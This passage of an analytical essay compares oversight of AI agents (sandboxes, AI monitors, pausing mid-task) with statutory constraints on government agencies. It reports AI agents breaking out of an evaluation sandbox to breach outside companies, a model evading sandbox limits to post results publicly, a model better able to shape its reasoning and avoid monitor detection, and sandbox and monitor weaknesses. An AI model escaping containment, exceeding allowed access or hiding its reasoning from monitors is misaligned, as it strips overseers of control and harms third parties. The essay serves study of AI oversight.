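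Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. With a sandbox, the principal makes fewer decisions during the task but more before it. Legislators make a similar trade when they set an agency's procedures in advance.

### The nearest relatives in government

A sandbox's boundary is most like a limit on jurisdiction. A 1999 magazine article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes how the American Constitution limits each part of government. A government body must first find a grant of power that covers what it wants to do, and only then does it matter whether another provision forbids the act. Codex's list of approved sites works in much the same way. Once the list is in force, the agent can reach an outside site only if someone has added it, and a rule that blocks a site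 overrides a rule that allows it. Both kinds of limit start from no authority and add to it, although the sandbox makes unavailable what the statutory limit forbids.

A demonstration project, like a sandbox, limits how far a mistake can spread and gives people a result to examine before wider use. For example, Congress might let the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, pay hospitals in a new way in a few regions for five years. But the project affects real patients and hospitals, and it tests a policy rather than the agency's reliability.

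Epstein and O'Halloran code demonstration projects as delegation, not as a constraint. This makes sense because the law lets the agency do something it otherwise could not, even if the project is limited. A sandbox, by contrast, only takes options away, although it can accompany more delegation. Anthropic notes that a tight boundary allows a principal to relax oversight, and one of its setups exists so that Claude Code can run unattended. The extra freedom comes from the principal's decision to stop requiring approvals.

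Regulatory sandboxes share the name, but they relax some rules for firms rather than confine the regulator. In a typical one, a financial regulator lets a few firms try a new product on a limited number of real customers under closer supervision. If anything, the regulator gains discretion, since it often decides which firms may enter and which rules to relax.

None of these similar constraints lets an agency act first on a copy of the world. A copy of a program, by contrast, can be nearly perfect. The tax error appears in the copy as it does in the original, the same tests detect it, and the repaired code is the finished product. An agency that regulates air pollution acts on power companies, drivers, state officials and judges, and much of a policy's effect depends on how they respond. Congress can order the agency to forecast those responses, but it cannot give the agency a copy of these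 people and companies to test the policy on.

Agencies have substitutes for a sandbox, each with a weakness. Public comments on a proposed rule may reveal mistakes before it has legal force, but commenters have reasons to exaggerate what the rule would cost them. Economic models leave out whatever their makers did not consider. A demonstration project avoids both problems because it is real, but for the same reason nobody can undo its effects if it goes badly, such as a hospital's financial losses during the trial.

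Whether work can be tried on a copy first depends on the kind of work, not on whether a person or an AI system does it. A government programmer can repair a benefits system on a test copy, as an AI agent would. An AI agent that negotiates with suppliers can't practice on a copy of them, and neither can an agency, because no such copy exists. A sandbox has no single statutory counterpart, but parts of it do. Its boundary resembles jurisdiction, and its release step resembles a rule that a decision takes effect only after someone approves it. Acting first on a realistic copy has no good counterpart in the statutes that direct agencies.

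### How sandboxes fail

Some failures come from settings that are easy to misread. Codex has one setting for network access and another for the proxy that enforces the list of approved sites. A user who turns on only the first gives the agent unrestricted access to the internet, although both settings work as described. Anthropic warns in its documentation that Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers the commands the agent runs but not its file-editing tools or its connections to outside tools, which still run directly on the user's computer. Two firms that say their agent is "in a sandbox" could therefore mean very different things.

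Newly written parts also tend to be weaker than old ones. Anthropic found that the standard isolation software in its products held up, while the parts it built around that software had flaws. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, it received several reports that Claude Code acted on a project's settings before the user agreed to trust the project.

Harm can come through an approved site even when the sandbox works as intended. Outsiders showed Anthropic that files could leave Cowork through the company's own online service, which Cowork must contact to function. Anthropic concluded that its list of approved sites, which it had thought of as a list of places, grants the agent every function available at each site. It now checks that requests to its own service belong to the user's session. Legislators face a similar problem when a grant of authority covers more than they intended.

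The limits can still prevent harm when the agent's judgement fails. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a harmful request, and the agent carried it out in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from the real user, so the agent had little reason to suspect it. Anthropic says only limits on files and outgoing traffic would have worked.

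Isolation can also make an agent harder to watch. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why their usual software could not monitor the agent. The virtual machine that confined the agent also kept that software out. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

A developer who accepts a thousand changed lines without reading them puts the agent's work into use unchecked, which defeats the purpose of the sandbox even if the agent never breached it. Sandboxes may encourage this if they replace many small requests for approval with one long review at the end. Agents also increasingly keep notes and memory files from one session to the next, so some material carries over without anyone deciding to release it. Anthropic warns that a harmful instruction in one of these files comes back each time the agent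 starts.

### When agents under test reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated". The isolation was partial, because the environment had one permitted channel for installing software packages. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they gained it by exploiting flaws in that channel.

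They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and took control of part of a customer's application at Modal, a cloud provider. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data. It also found that its models had used a few accounts on outside services during other evaluations. Anthropic reports that Claude models have sometimes left a sandbox to complete a task.

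An internal team at OpenAI saw forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with a related problem in early July did not know how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, analysed the incident, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. The public account of the earlier weeks therefore depends heavily on OpenAI.

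An agent repairing an invoicing program is probably less likely to do this, because the test asked agents to break into software and OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards. In a later evaluation of its own product, OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and surrounding software of the public version of ChatGPT. But a sandbox is supposed to contain an agent whatever it tries, and OpenAI had tested and validated this one.

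After the incident, OpenAI quarantined the research model most responsible and began building more isolated sandboxes. It redesigned its network controls so that one compromised program or service should not be enough to open a path to the internet, and it continuously tests the boundaries with its own models. It now requires other AI systems to monitor the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI had such monitors before the incident but did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

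## Using one AI system to monitor another

A sandbox limits what an AI agent can reach, but it doesn't show the principal what the agent is doing inside those limits. A person would struggle to keep watch, because an agent may take hundreds of steps while the person reads one page of its log. Developers therefore use a monitor, a second AI system that reviews the agent's actions or reasoning and can flag or block them. A monitor can keep up with the speed and scale that worried Kolt, but it is harder to establish whether it notices the right things.

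### From observation to alarm

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model the company released in September, sorts monitors by what they can see. One kind sees the agent's actions, meaning its tool calls (requests to run a command, open a file or use another program), their results, and its answer to the user. Another sees only the chain of thought, the reasoning the agent writes out as it works. The monitors OpenAI runs on Astra in practice see both.

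A monitor can often detect serious harm from an agent's actions alone, since deleting a database looks bad whatever the agent's reasons. Actions reveal less when the harm is a job done badly. If an agent produces weak safety research, its actions may look the same whether it lacked the ability or held back on purpose, but its reasoning might show which.

A monitor can also check the model's internal activity, the numbers the network computes as it produces each word. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which small detectors check the internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems that cost more to run. These read the tool calls, any available reasoning and the full sequence of activity for signs of problems such as data theft and unauthorised access. OpenAI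 aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. For a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

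The monitor also needs to see enough of the task at once. Opening a staff file and emailing a supplier may each be harmless, but an agent that copies the file into the email has disclosed private data. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company began monitoring whole sequences of actions after a model built for very long tasks misbehaved in ways that earlier checks had missed. The new monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

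The monitor scores the evidence it reads, and somebody has to decide which scores lead to which responses. OpenAI's scale for misbehaviour runs from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Level 4 covers behaviour that seems to be part of a broader plan against the principal's wishes. A firm might log everything at level 1, send level 3 to a person and stop the agent at level 4. Some monitors act without waiting for a person. In Codex, a feature called Auto-review has a second model check certain commands that would run outside the sandbox. It blocks the ones it judges unsafe and tells the agent not to try anything similar.

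Lowering a monitor's threshold catches more harmful actions but also interrupts more harmless ones. Missed harmful actions and needless interruptions both do harm, and their relative number depends heavily on how rare harmful actions are.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. A person who spent five minutes on each alarm would need about 840 hours to review them all.

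The monitor in this example is fairly accurate, but it raises many false alarms because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by almost ten thousand to one. A stricter threshold would only partly solve this. If it cut false flags to 0.1% of harmless actions while catching 70% of harmful ones, reviewers would still face about 14 false alarms for every true one, and the monitor would miss 30 harmful actions. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may also start to dismiss alarms by habit, much as users of coding agents approve nearly every request.

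Developers publish some figures on alarms from monitors in use, but not enough to fill in this example with real numbers. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff with Astra in place of the original model, then ran its monitor on the results. The monitor flagged 34 tasks at level 3 or above and 13.62% of tasks, about 7,400, at levels 1 or 2. People checking every flag would read more than 200 minor ones for each serious one. Some of the flags may be wrong.

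Level 4, the most important alarm, has so far gone off only in error or in artificial tests of the monitor, so all the evidence that it works comes from those tests. The lack of real detections doesn't count against the monitor, because the behaviour it is meant to detect may be very rare or may not have happened while it was running.

The company's July test of its sequence monitor has a similar limit. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the long-running model had misbehaved before. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the old ones, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. This is encouraging for failures OpenAI already knew about, but it is weak evidence about unfamiliar failures or false alarms. The company had to reduce false alarms afterwards because the first version interrupted people more than necessary.

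### When two monitors make the same mistakes

An obvious remedy for a monitor's mistakes is a second monitor. How much it helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes.

Suppose, again as an illustration, that each monitor misses 10% of harmful actions. If their errors are independent, both miss the same action 10% of 10% of the time, or 1%. If the errors are correlated, the chance that both miss is

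p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where p is the share that each monitor misses and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors, with 0 for independence and 1 for monitors that always fail together. With p at 0.1 and ρ at 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%. The second monitor still removes nearly half of the misses, but the pair fails more than five times as often as someone who assumed independence would expect.

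Correlation does even more damage when the second monitor is meant to weed out false alarms. The table extends the earlier example of a million actions, 100 of them harmful, to two equally good monitors. It applies the same formula to false alarms, replacing 0.1 with 0.01.

| Arrangement | Independent errors: harmful actions missed | Independent errors: false alarms | Correlation of 0.5: harmful actions missed | Correlation of 0.5: false alarms |
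|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 10 | 9,999 | 10 | 9,999 |
| Alarm if either monitor flags | 1 | 19,898 | 5.5 | 14,949 |
| Alarm only if both flag | 19 | 100 | 14.5 | 5,049 |

Requiring both monitors to agree leaves few enough false alarms for a small team to read in a day if the monitors' errors are independent, but half of the false alarms remain if the errors are correlated.

Good evidence shows that language models share errors, although most of it comes from exams. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the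 figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, and one closely related pair gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that pattern holds for monitoring, using the two most accurate models is a poor way to get independent judgments.

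A newer test found even more overlap. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. A monitoring system could instead raise an alarm whenever any one model objects. That would make use of a lone model that is right, but it would also increase the number of false alarms, as the middle row of the table shows.

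None of these percentages can be used in place of the 0.5 in the example, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong, and ρ also depends on how often both are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure closer to what a principal needs. It divides the number of cases in which two models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. Two monitors that both miss a harmful action have given the same wrong answer, so the pair in the example would score about 5% if their errors were independent and about 38% if the correlation were 0.5. A firm could calculate the figure for its own monitors by running them on cases where it already knows the answer.

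Agents and monitors can share errors too. Kim and colleagues had some models grade others and found that the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. A grader that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark it as correct. Graders also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked down right answers they would have got wrong. Both errors could affect a firm that uses an older model to monitor its newest agent.

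### Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor

Monitoring an agent by reading its reasoning works only if the reasoning shows what led to the action. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its model Astra, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor this way than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The company measured this with tests in which Astra does a task and a second model answers a question about what Astra did. In some tests, the task includes a hint, and the testers check whether the monitor can tell that the hint changed Astra's answer. In others, the monitor judges whether a piece of code cheats to pass a check. For most lengths of reasoning, monitors that read Astra's reasoning, either alone or with its actions, did worse than they had with GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that saw only actions did better than they had with Sol, though OpenAI attributes part of this gain to quirks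 of the tests.

Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter reasoning, which was sometimes almost empty and often left out the evidence the monitor needed. When Astra wrote more, most of the gap closed. A few tests were exceptions. In one, on health questions, the testers' change to the input shifted Astra's answers, but the written reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

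Astra also has more control over how it writes its reasoning. OpenAI tests this by asking a model to solve a problem while following a rule about its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. A low score is reassuring, since a model that can't follow such a rule probably can't disguise its reasoning either. For reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5. OpenAI is still looking for the cause. It also reports that Astra could sometimes avoid detection when testers instructed it to.

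OpenAI released Astra anyway because its other tests suggested that the model misbehaves less. In the replay of staff coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 serious flags and Astra received 34. This comparison is less informative than it appears, because the monitor relied on the chain of thought, and a model whose reasoning reveals less would get fewer flags even if it behaved no better. Tests of outcomes are more persuasive. In simulated office work without an added policy on when to ask for confirmation, Astra did something unwanted, such as making an unauthorised purchase, in 3.4% of cases, against 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra probably does behave better, but it is also harder to read, which makes it harder to decide how much to trust the next model.

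Fortune (2026) reports that several outside experts objected to Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same parts of the network repeatedly. They mainly feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique until models did all their reasoning in a form that people can't read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but warns that further declines of this size would soon leave it much less confident in its current monitors.

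### Patrols, alarms and auditors

Congress has long faced a similar false-alarm problem, since it can examine only a little of what agencies do and most of what it examines is fine. In a 1984 article, Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two responses. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress itself inspects a sample of agency activity for violations, for instance through hearings and studies. In "fire alarm" oversight, it relies on complaints from citizens and interest groups, who need information and legal rights to make them. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms, because patrols spend time on conduct that nobody objects to and, since they only sample, miss some of what citizens would complain about.

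An AI monitor works like a patrol, except that it can check every action instead of a sample. Adding a fifth to computing costs is a real expense, but Congress might patrol more if it could inspect every agency decision for that price. People still have limited attention, so they have to decide which of the monitor's flags to read.

Fire alarms also have an advantage that a better monitor doesn't replace. A supplier who hasn't been paid will notice, whatever blind spots the agent and its monitor share. Complaints arrive late and complainers exaggerate, but complaints are useful as a second check because their errors have little to do with a language model's.

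Of the fourteen statutory categories, direct oversight is the most similar to monitoring. One example is an audit by the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), which works for Congress. The office usually studies a programme after the agency has acted, then makes recommendations that the agency may decline. Inspectors general, by contrast, work inside agencies under a 1978 law, with access to agency records, and report both to the head of the agency and to Congress. An inspector general who finds an especially serious problem must immediately tell the agency head, who then has seven days to pass the report to Congress. OpenAI's system escalates problems in a similar way, but within minutes.

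Auditors and inspectors general can expose a decision but generally can't stop it. White House review of proposed regulations can hold one up before it takes effect, which makes it a better comparison for a monitor that blocks. Under a 1993 executive order, agencies submit their significant regulations for review, including any expected to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. Unlike a monitor's score, which selects decisions by how suspicious they look, this rule selects them by how much is at stake. Auto-review does some of both, because it checks only certain commands that would leave the sandbox and then judges whether they are safe.

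A monitor's place among the statutory categories depends on what happens after it flags an action. The monitor is a form of direct oversight if a person gets a report, but it is closer to "executive action required" if the action can't proceed until the monitor clears it.

### Which differences are of kind

Government already reviews every decision in some areas where decisions are few. The White House office, for example, reviews every regulation that meets its test. An AI monitor extends this practice to millions of small actions, but it covers only the actions the principal has it check. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's evaluations were unmonitored.

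Speed is also a difference of degree, though a large one. It mainly determines whether a check comes before or after the harm. A monitor that takes two seconds can stop a payment that a monitor taking an hour could only report, and government already has both kinds of check.

An overseer that is the same model as the agent it oversees is harder to match to a statutory constraint. The law protects an inspector general's independence by separating the inspector's interests from the agency's. The head of the agency generally may not stop an audit, and Congress receives the findings even if they embarrass the head. These rules protect an honest inspector from pressure, but they would not help a monitor that misses a problem because it would have made the same choice as the agent. Even a monitor from a rival company, which has no reason to protect the agent, may share the agent's errors.

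A firm can accidentally use the same model as both agent and monitor if it buys them from two vendors who both rent that model. No agency can appoint an exact duplicate of its own head as inspector general, which is presumably why administrative law doesn't address the problem. Human auditors do share blind spots, since they attend the same schools and learn the same methods, and whole professions have overlooked the same danger. In this respect, two models from different companies may differ from two human auditors only in degree. A duplicate monitor still has some value, because a model instructed to look for harm may notice things it overlooked while working on the task, but the principal can't assume that it offers a second opinion.

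### Reading reasoning and requiring reasons

The remaining difference is access to the agent's reasoning, which Caputo relates to agencies' duty to explain their decisions. In the *Chenery* litigation of the 1940s, the Supreme Court held that judges must assess an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time, not on better ones its lawyers thought of later. In *State Farm* (1983), the Court rejected the government's repeal of a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts, partly because the agency had never explained why it didn't simply require airbags.

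Caputo's comparison is good as far as the purpose goes. A firm that can't tell whether its agent wrote good code can still read how the agent arrived at it, much as a court reviews an agency's reasons without redoing the science.

An agency writes its reasons for a court, after long discussion and legal review, and they are understood as a justification. A model's chain of thought is closer to working notes, and the less the model wrote it for a reader, the more useful it is to a monitor. Courts sometimes look beyond an agency's stated reasons. In 2019, the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because other documents showed that it was contrived. A court can do this only when someone sues, but a monitor that reads both an agent's actions and its reasoning can look for the same sort of mismatch in every task.

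Enforcement also differs, because the duty to give reasons relies on penalties, while chain-of-thought monitoring may depend on developers withholding them, at least in training. When courts strike down decisions that rest on bad reasons, agencies respond by writing more careful explanations. This improves some decisions but also produces a lot of defensive paperwork, which Caputo counts among the system's drawbacks. If a developer punished a model in training whenever its reasoning looked bad, the model might learn to write reasoning that looks good and go on acting as before, and its reasoning would no longer give the monitor reliable evidence. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that its training did not directly grade Astra's reasoning in any significant way, and it is looking for training methods that make reasoning easier to monitor without encouraging concealment.

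Developers can also check whether a model's stated reasons are true by rerunning its decision under different conditions. OpenAI's hint tests give a model the same problem with and without a hint and compare the answers. If the hint changes the answer and the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the reasoning has left out a cause. A judge cannot rerun an official's decision without a senator's telephone call to see whether the result would have been different.

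Monitoring a model's internal activity has no counterpart among the statutory constraints on agencies. An inspector general can demand an official's emails and question the official under oath, but these sources show only what the official wrote or said. Detectors that read a network's internal activity don't depend on what the model writes, which makes them attractive if written reasoning becomes less informative. OpenAI is investigating them as an alternative to reading the chain of thought. In the system it described in August, they serve only as the first filter, and the AI systems that investigate further still rely on the agent's actions and any reasoning it has written down.

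## Pausing an agent in the middle of a task

Pausing an agent stops it without ending its task, which gives a person time to check whether a monitor's alarm is false. Stopping the software is usually easy. Most of the difficulty comes from what the agent has already started, which continues during the pause, and from what happens when the agent resumes.

### From trigger to resumption

A person pressing a stop button, a monitor raising an alarm, or a rule that developers set in advance can trigger a pause. *Just A Rather Very Intelligent Spoken Agent* (2026) describes an assistant that holds back a working agent's next action when its tools keep failing, when it stops making progress, or when it is about to do something risky and irreversible. Claude Code has a simpler rule for its auto mode, in which an automated check replaces most requests for approval. According to Anthropic, if the check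 blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

The software then halts the agent at a safe point, when no action is half finished. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, found that a stop enforced by the surrounding software worked in all 120 trials, whereas agents that were only asked to stop did so 23% of the time.

Next, the software saves a checkpoint, which might hold the conversation so far, the results of the agent's tool calls and its place in the plan. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the agent does not have to keep running while it waits, so a review can take days. *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (2026), a guide to a widely used framework for building agents, warns that without a checkpoint, a high-risk case can't finish after the interruption.

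A reviewer looks at what the agent proposes to do and lets it continue, amends the task or cancels it. To resume, the software reloads the checkpoint and adds the reviewer's answer.

Agents often fail to complete a task after a user amends it. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave six models 165 tasks on websites and sent a new message 60% of the way through each task. When the message added a requirement, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 55% of the tasks within thirty further actions, and the weakest completed about 23%. The comparison runs never received the new message, so these figures don't separate the effect of the interruption from the difficulty of the tasks. Newer models may do better.

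### Pausing, approving and shutting down

The power to pause an agent only lets someone make it wait. A mistaken pause often causes no more than a delay, so a firm might let everyone on the night shift pause the agent but only the finance director approve a large payment.

Pausing an agent gives someone time to approve or reject its next step, but doesn't guarantee that anyone will. The firm has to choose whether the agent stays paused, cancels the task or goes ahead if nobody answers. Going ahead treats silence as approval, which is reasonable for booking a meeting room but reckless for a bank transfer. A manager can also give approval without a pause, for example by authorising all stationery orders under $50 in advance.

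In a permanent shutdown, the principal doesn't intend to resume the agent. Someone should cancel the agent's credentials and decide whether to keep the checkpoint for an investigation. Someone also has to take over the agent's unfinished work, which is easy to forget because the agent will no longer send reminders about it.

### An order placed but not paid for

Suppose a firm's AI agent orders forty laptops for $48,000 late on a Friday afternoon. The supplier reserves them for 24 hours while it waits for payment, but the firm requires a person to approve any payment above $10,000. The agent stops, the software saves a checkpoint, and a request for approval goes to a manager who has just left for the weekend.

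The pause has worked as designed. But on Saturday the reservation expires and the supplier sells the laptops to another customer. On Monday morning a colleague who needs them sees that none are coming and orders forty from a different shop. The manager then approves the payment. The agent resumes from a checkpoint that lists the order as open, so it may pay for an order that no longer exists. If it notices and orders again, the firm could end up with eighty laptops.

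The firm should have made the agent pause before placing the order rather than before paying. Stopping before the order would have had no consequences, but afterwards the supplier was waiting to be paid. A rule that requires a pause only before payments misses this, and so might a rule that covers only irreversible actions, because the firm could still have cancelled the order on Friday evening. The newsletter Latent Space reports that only 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible in Anthropic's study of millions of interactions with AI agents. Pausing before each of those would be practical, but it would not catch every action that creates a deadline.

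If the software halts the agent after it has sent a payment but before the confirmation arrives, the checkpoint will show no payment, and the agent may pay twice after resuming. Payment services can prevent this by attaching a unique reference to each request and refusing to charge the same reference again.

Frameworks for building agents differ in how well they handle such cases. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested five of them. CrewAI's documentation promised that restoring a checkpoint would not repeat completed work, but in the test it ran a completed step again, and the final saved state looked as if the step had run only once. If that step charged a card, the customer would pay twice and the agent's records would not show the error. LlamaIndex Workflows warns developers that some earlier work will repeat and tells them to make that work safe to repeat.

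LangGraph had a different fault. When a reviewer returned to a saved approval and gave a different answer, the agent acted on the first answer again. This happened in all 80 of Khan's runs with two Claude models. Khan is an independent researcher and had not yet released his code. He tested particular versions, and the developers may have fixed the fault since. Still, a firm that moves an agent from one framework to another has good reason to test what happens after a pause.

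### Tasks spread over several agents

If one agent orders the laptops and another pays for them, pausing the first doesn't stop the second, which may already have received a message to pay.

Pausing both agents can leave their checkpoints inconsistent. If the software saves the ordering agent's state just after it sends the message, and the paying agent's state just before the message arrives, neither checkpoint contains the message, and the paying agent won't pay when the two resume. If the software instead saves the ordering agent's state too early, the paying agent may have a record of paying for an order that the ordering agent has no record of placing, and the ordering agent may place it again. In 1985, Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport published a method that avoids such mismatches by recording a consistent state across communicating processes, but it doesn't cover the supplier, who is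 outside the system.

One approval can also cause an action to be carried out several times. Khan had several processes pick up the same approval at once and found that in 36 of 40 test conditions, every process carried out the approved action every time. Several payments could therefore go out when a manager had approved only one. In Khan's repaired version, each process must claim the approval in a shared record before acting, and only one succeeds.

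### Resuming with old information

The obvious remedy for the expired laptop order is for the agent to check the facts again when it resumes. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) show in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* that the timing of the check and what it looks for both matter. They tested sixteen operations on computer systems, such as putting a new dataset into use, and changed the underlying records after an agent had read them but before it acted. Some changes made the action unsafe, such as the data failing a quality check, while others, such as a new entry by an auditor, were harmless.

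Checking the records and then acting in a separate step produced unsafe results in 45.5% of scripted tests, the same as not checking at all, because the researchers deliberately changed the records between the two steps. The check has to be part of the action. One such check blocked the action whenever the record's version number had changed. It prevented every unsafe action in the main tests but also blocked 80% of the actions that were still safe. A narrower check, which covered only the facts that made the action safe, blocked no safe actions and prevented every unsafe action its designers had planned for. However, it missed all five additional hazards that they had left off its list.

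These rates reflect the design of the tests, not how often records change in ordinary work. But the last result applies directly to the laptop order. Developers would probably think to check that the order is still open and the price unchanged, but fewer would think to check whether a colleague has bought forty laptops somewhere else.

### Reviewers who approve by habit

A pause achieves little if the reviewer approves without looking. The high approval rates among Claude Code users don't show how often this happens. In 2026 Anthropic ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

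Anthropic published the study to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose. People might take more care with their employer's database. The low stakes explain less well why the testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after fifty or more requests, since the stakes were the same throughout.

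In the same company's data, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests to run a single command. Plans give people more to disagree with, so closer attention does not explain the whole gap. But the gap does suggest that pausing once to show the user the whole purchase, before the agent orders anything, would be more useful than pausing twenty times along the way.

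Experienced users also seem to rely less on approving each step and more on interrupting the agent. In Anthropic's study of agent use, which appears in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Interrupting takes more initiative than clicking to approve a step, and it only works if someone is watching at the right moment.

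### Pausing a run, a model or its training

The pauses discussed so far affect one run of an agent, or a few runs working together. In July 2026, OpenAI described a broader pause, in which it suspended its own staff's access to the long-running model after it misbehaved. The misbehaviour also led OpenAI to monitor whole sequences of actions.

Halting an agent can undo little of what it has already done, as one of the incidents behind that decision shows. OpenAI's staff had told the model to post the results of a research task only to an internal channel. The model got around its sandbox limits and posted the results on a public website, following the instructions of the benchmark it was working on. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

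During the suspension, OpenAI built tests from the failures it had seen and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks. It also gave users a better view of what the model was doing before restoring limited access. Several weeks later, it reported no serious attempts to get around the new safeguards.

Pausing one run stops one instance and leaves every other copy of the model running. Suspending access stops people from using the model at all. When access returns, the model may be a different one with different safeguards, whereas a paused run normally continues from where it stopped. Pausing training stops a model from changing but does not by itself stop anyone from using existing copies.

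The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI halted training of its most capable models in September after a research model gained limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on October 1. OpenAI ended an earlier halt, in August, more gradually. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes how the company assessed workloads one at a time and kept many paused until it could move them to more secure systems.

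In each case OpenAI decided when to stop and when it was safe to start again. Agencies usually have less control over their own pauses.

### Stays, waiting periods and shutdowns

American law has several ways to put an agency's work on hold. Under section 705 of title 5 of the United States Code, *Relief pending review* (2009), an agency may postpone the effective date of its action, such as a new regulation, while a court reviews it, if the agency finds that justice requires this. The court may also postpone the date, as far as necessary to prevent irreparable injury. In an essay for the *George Washington Law Review*, Chang distinguishes such a stay, which suspends the legal force of the action itself, from an injunction, which orders a person to act or not to act.

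Pausing an AI agent stops its work but leaves what it has already done in place. A court's stay does nearly the reverse, since it suspends an agency's action, such as a regulation, while the agency remains free to work. If an AI agent has already ordered laptops for a firm, the firm can suspend the order only if the supplier allows it.

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 generally prevents a major regulation from taking effect until at least sixty days after Congress receives it, which gives Congress time to pass a resolution against it. If the President signs the resolution, or Congress overrides a veto, the law treats the regulation as though it had never taken effect. The agency also can't issue one that is substantially the same unless a new law allows it, so the delay can lead to something much closer to a permanent shutdown than a pause.

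The Federal Land Policy and Management Act of 1976 sets ninety-day periods for Congress to review certain decisions about public land, and it places them differently depending on the decision. The government must wait ninety days before selling a tract of more than 2,500 acres. When it withdraws 5,000 acres or more from uses such as new mining claims, the withdrawal can take effect at once, and the act gave Congress ninety days to end it. This is sensible, because the government can reopen land to mining more easily than it can recover land it has sold. Designers of AI agents face the same choice between holding an action for review and letting it go ahead subject to reversal. (Congress was to use these vetoes without the President's signature, which the Supreme Court ruled unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983.)

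A lapse in funding is the closest equivalent to a pause, because it stops the people doing the work. The Antideficiency Act forbids agencies to spend money that Congress has not provided. It also forbids them to accept unpaid work, except in emergencies involving human life or property. When funding ran out on October 1, 2025, much of the federal government stopped for 43 days. Existing regulations stayed in force throughout, much as the laptop order stayed open.

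| Pause | What stops | What carries on | If nobody makes a decision |
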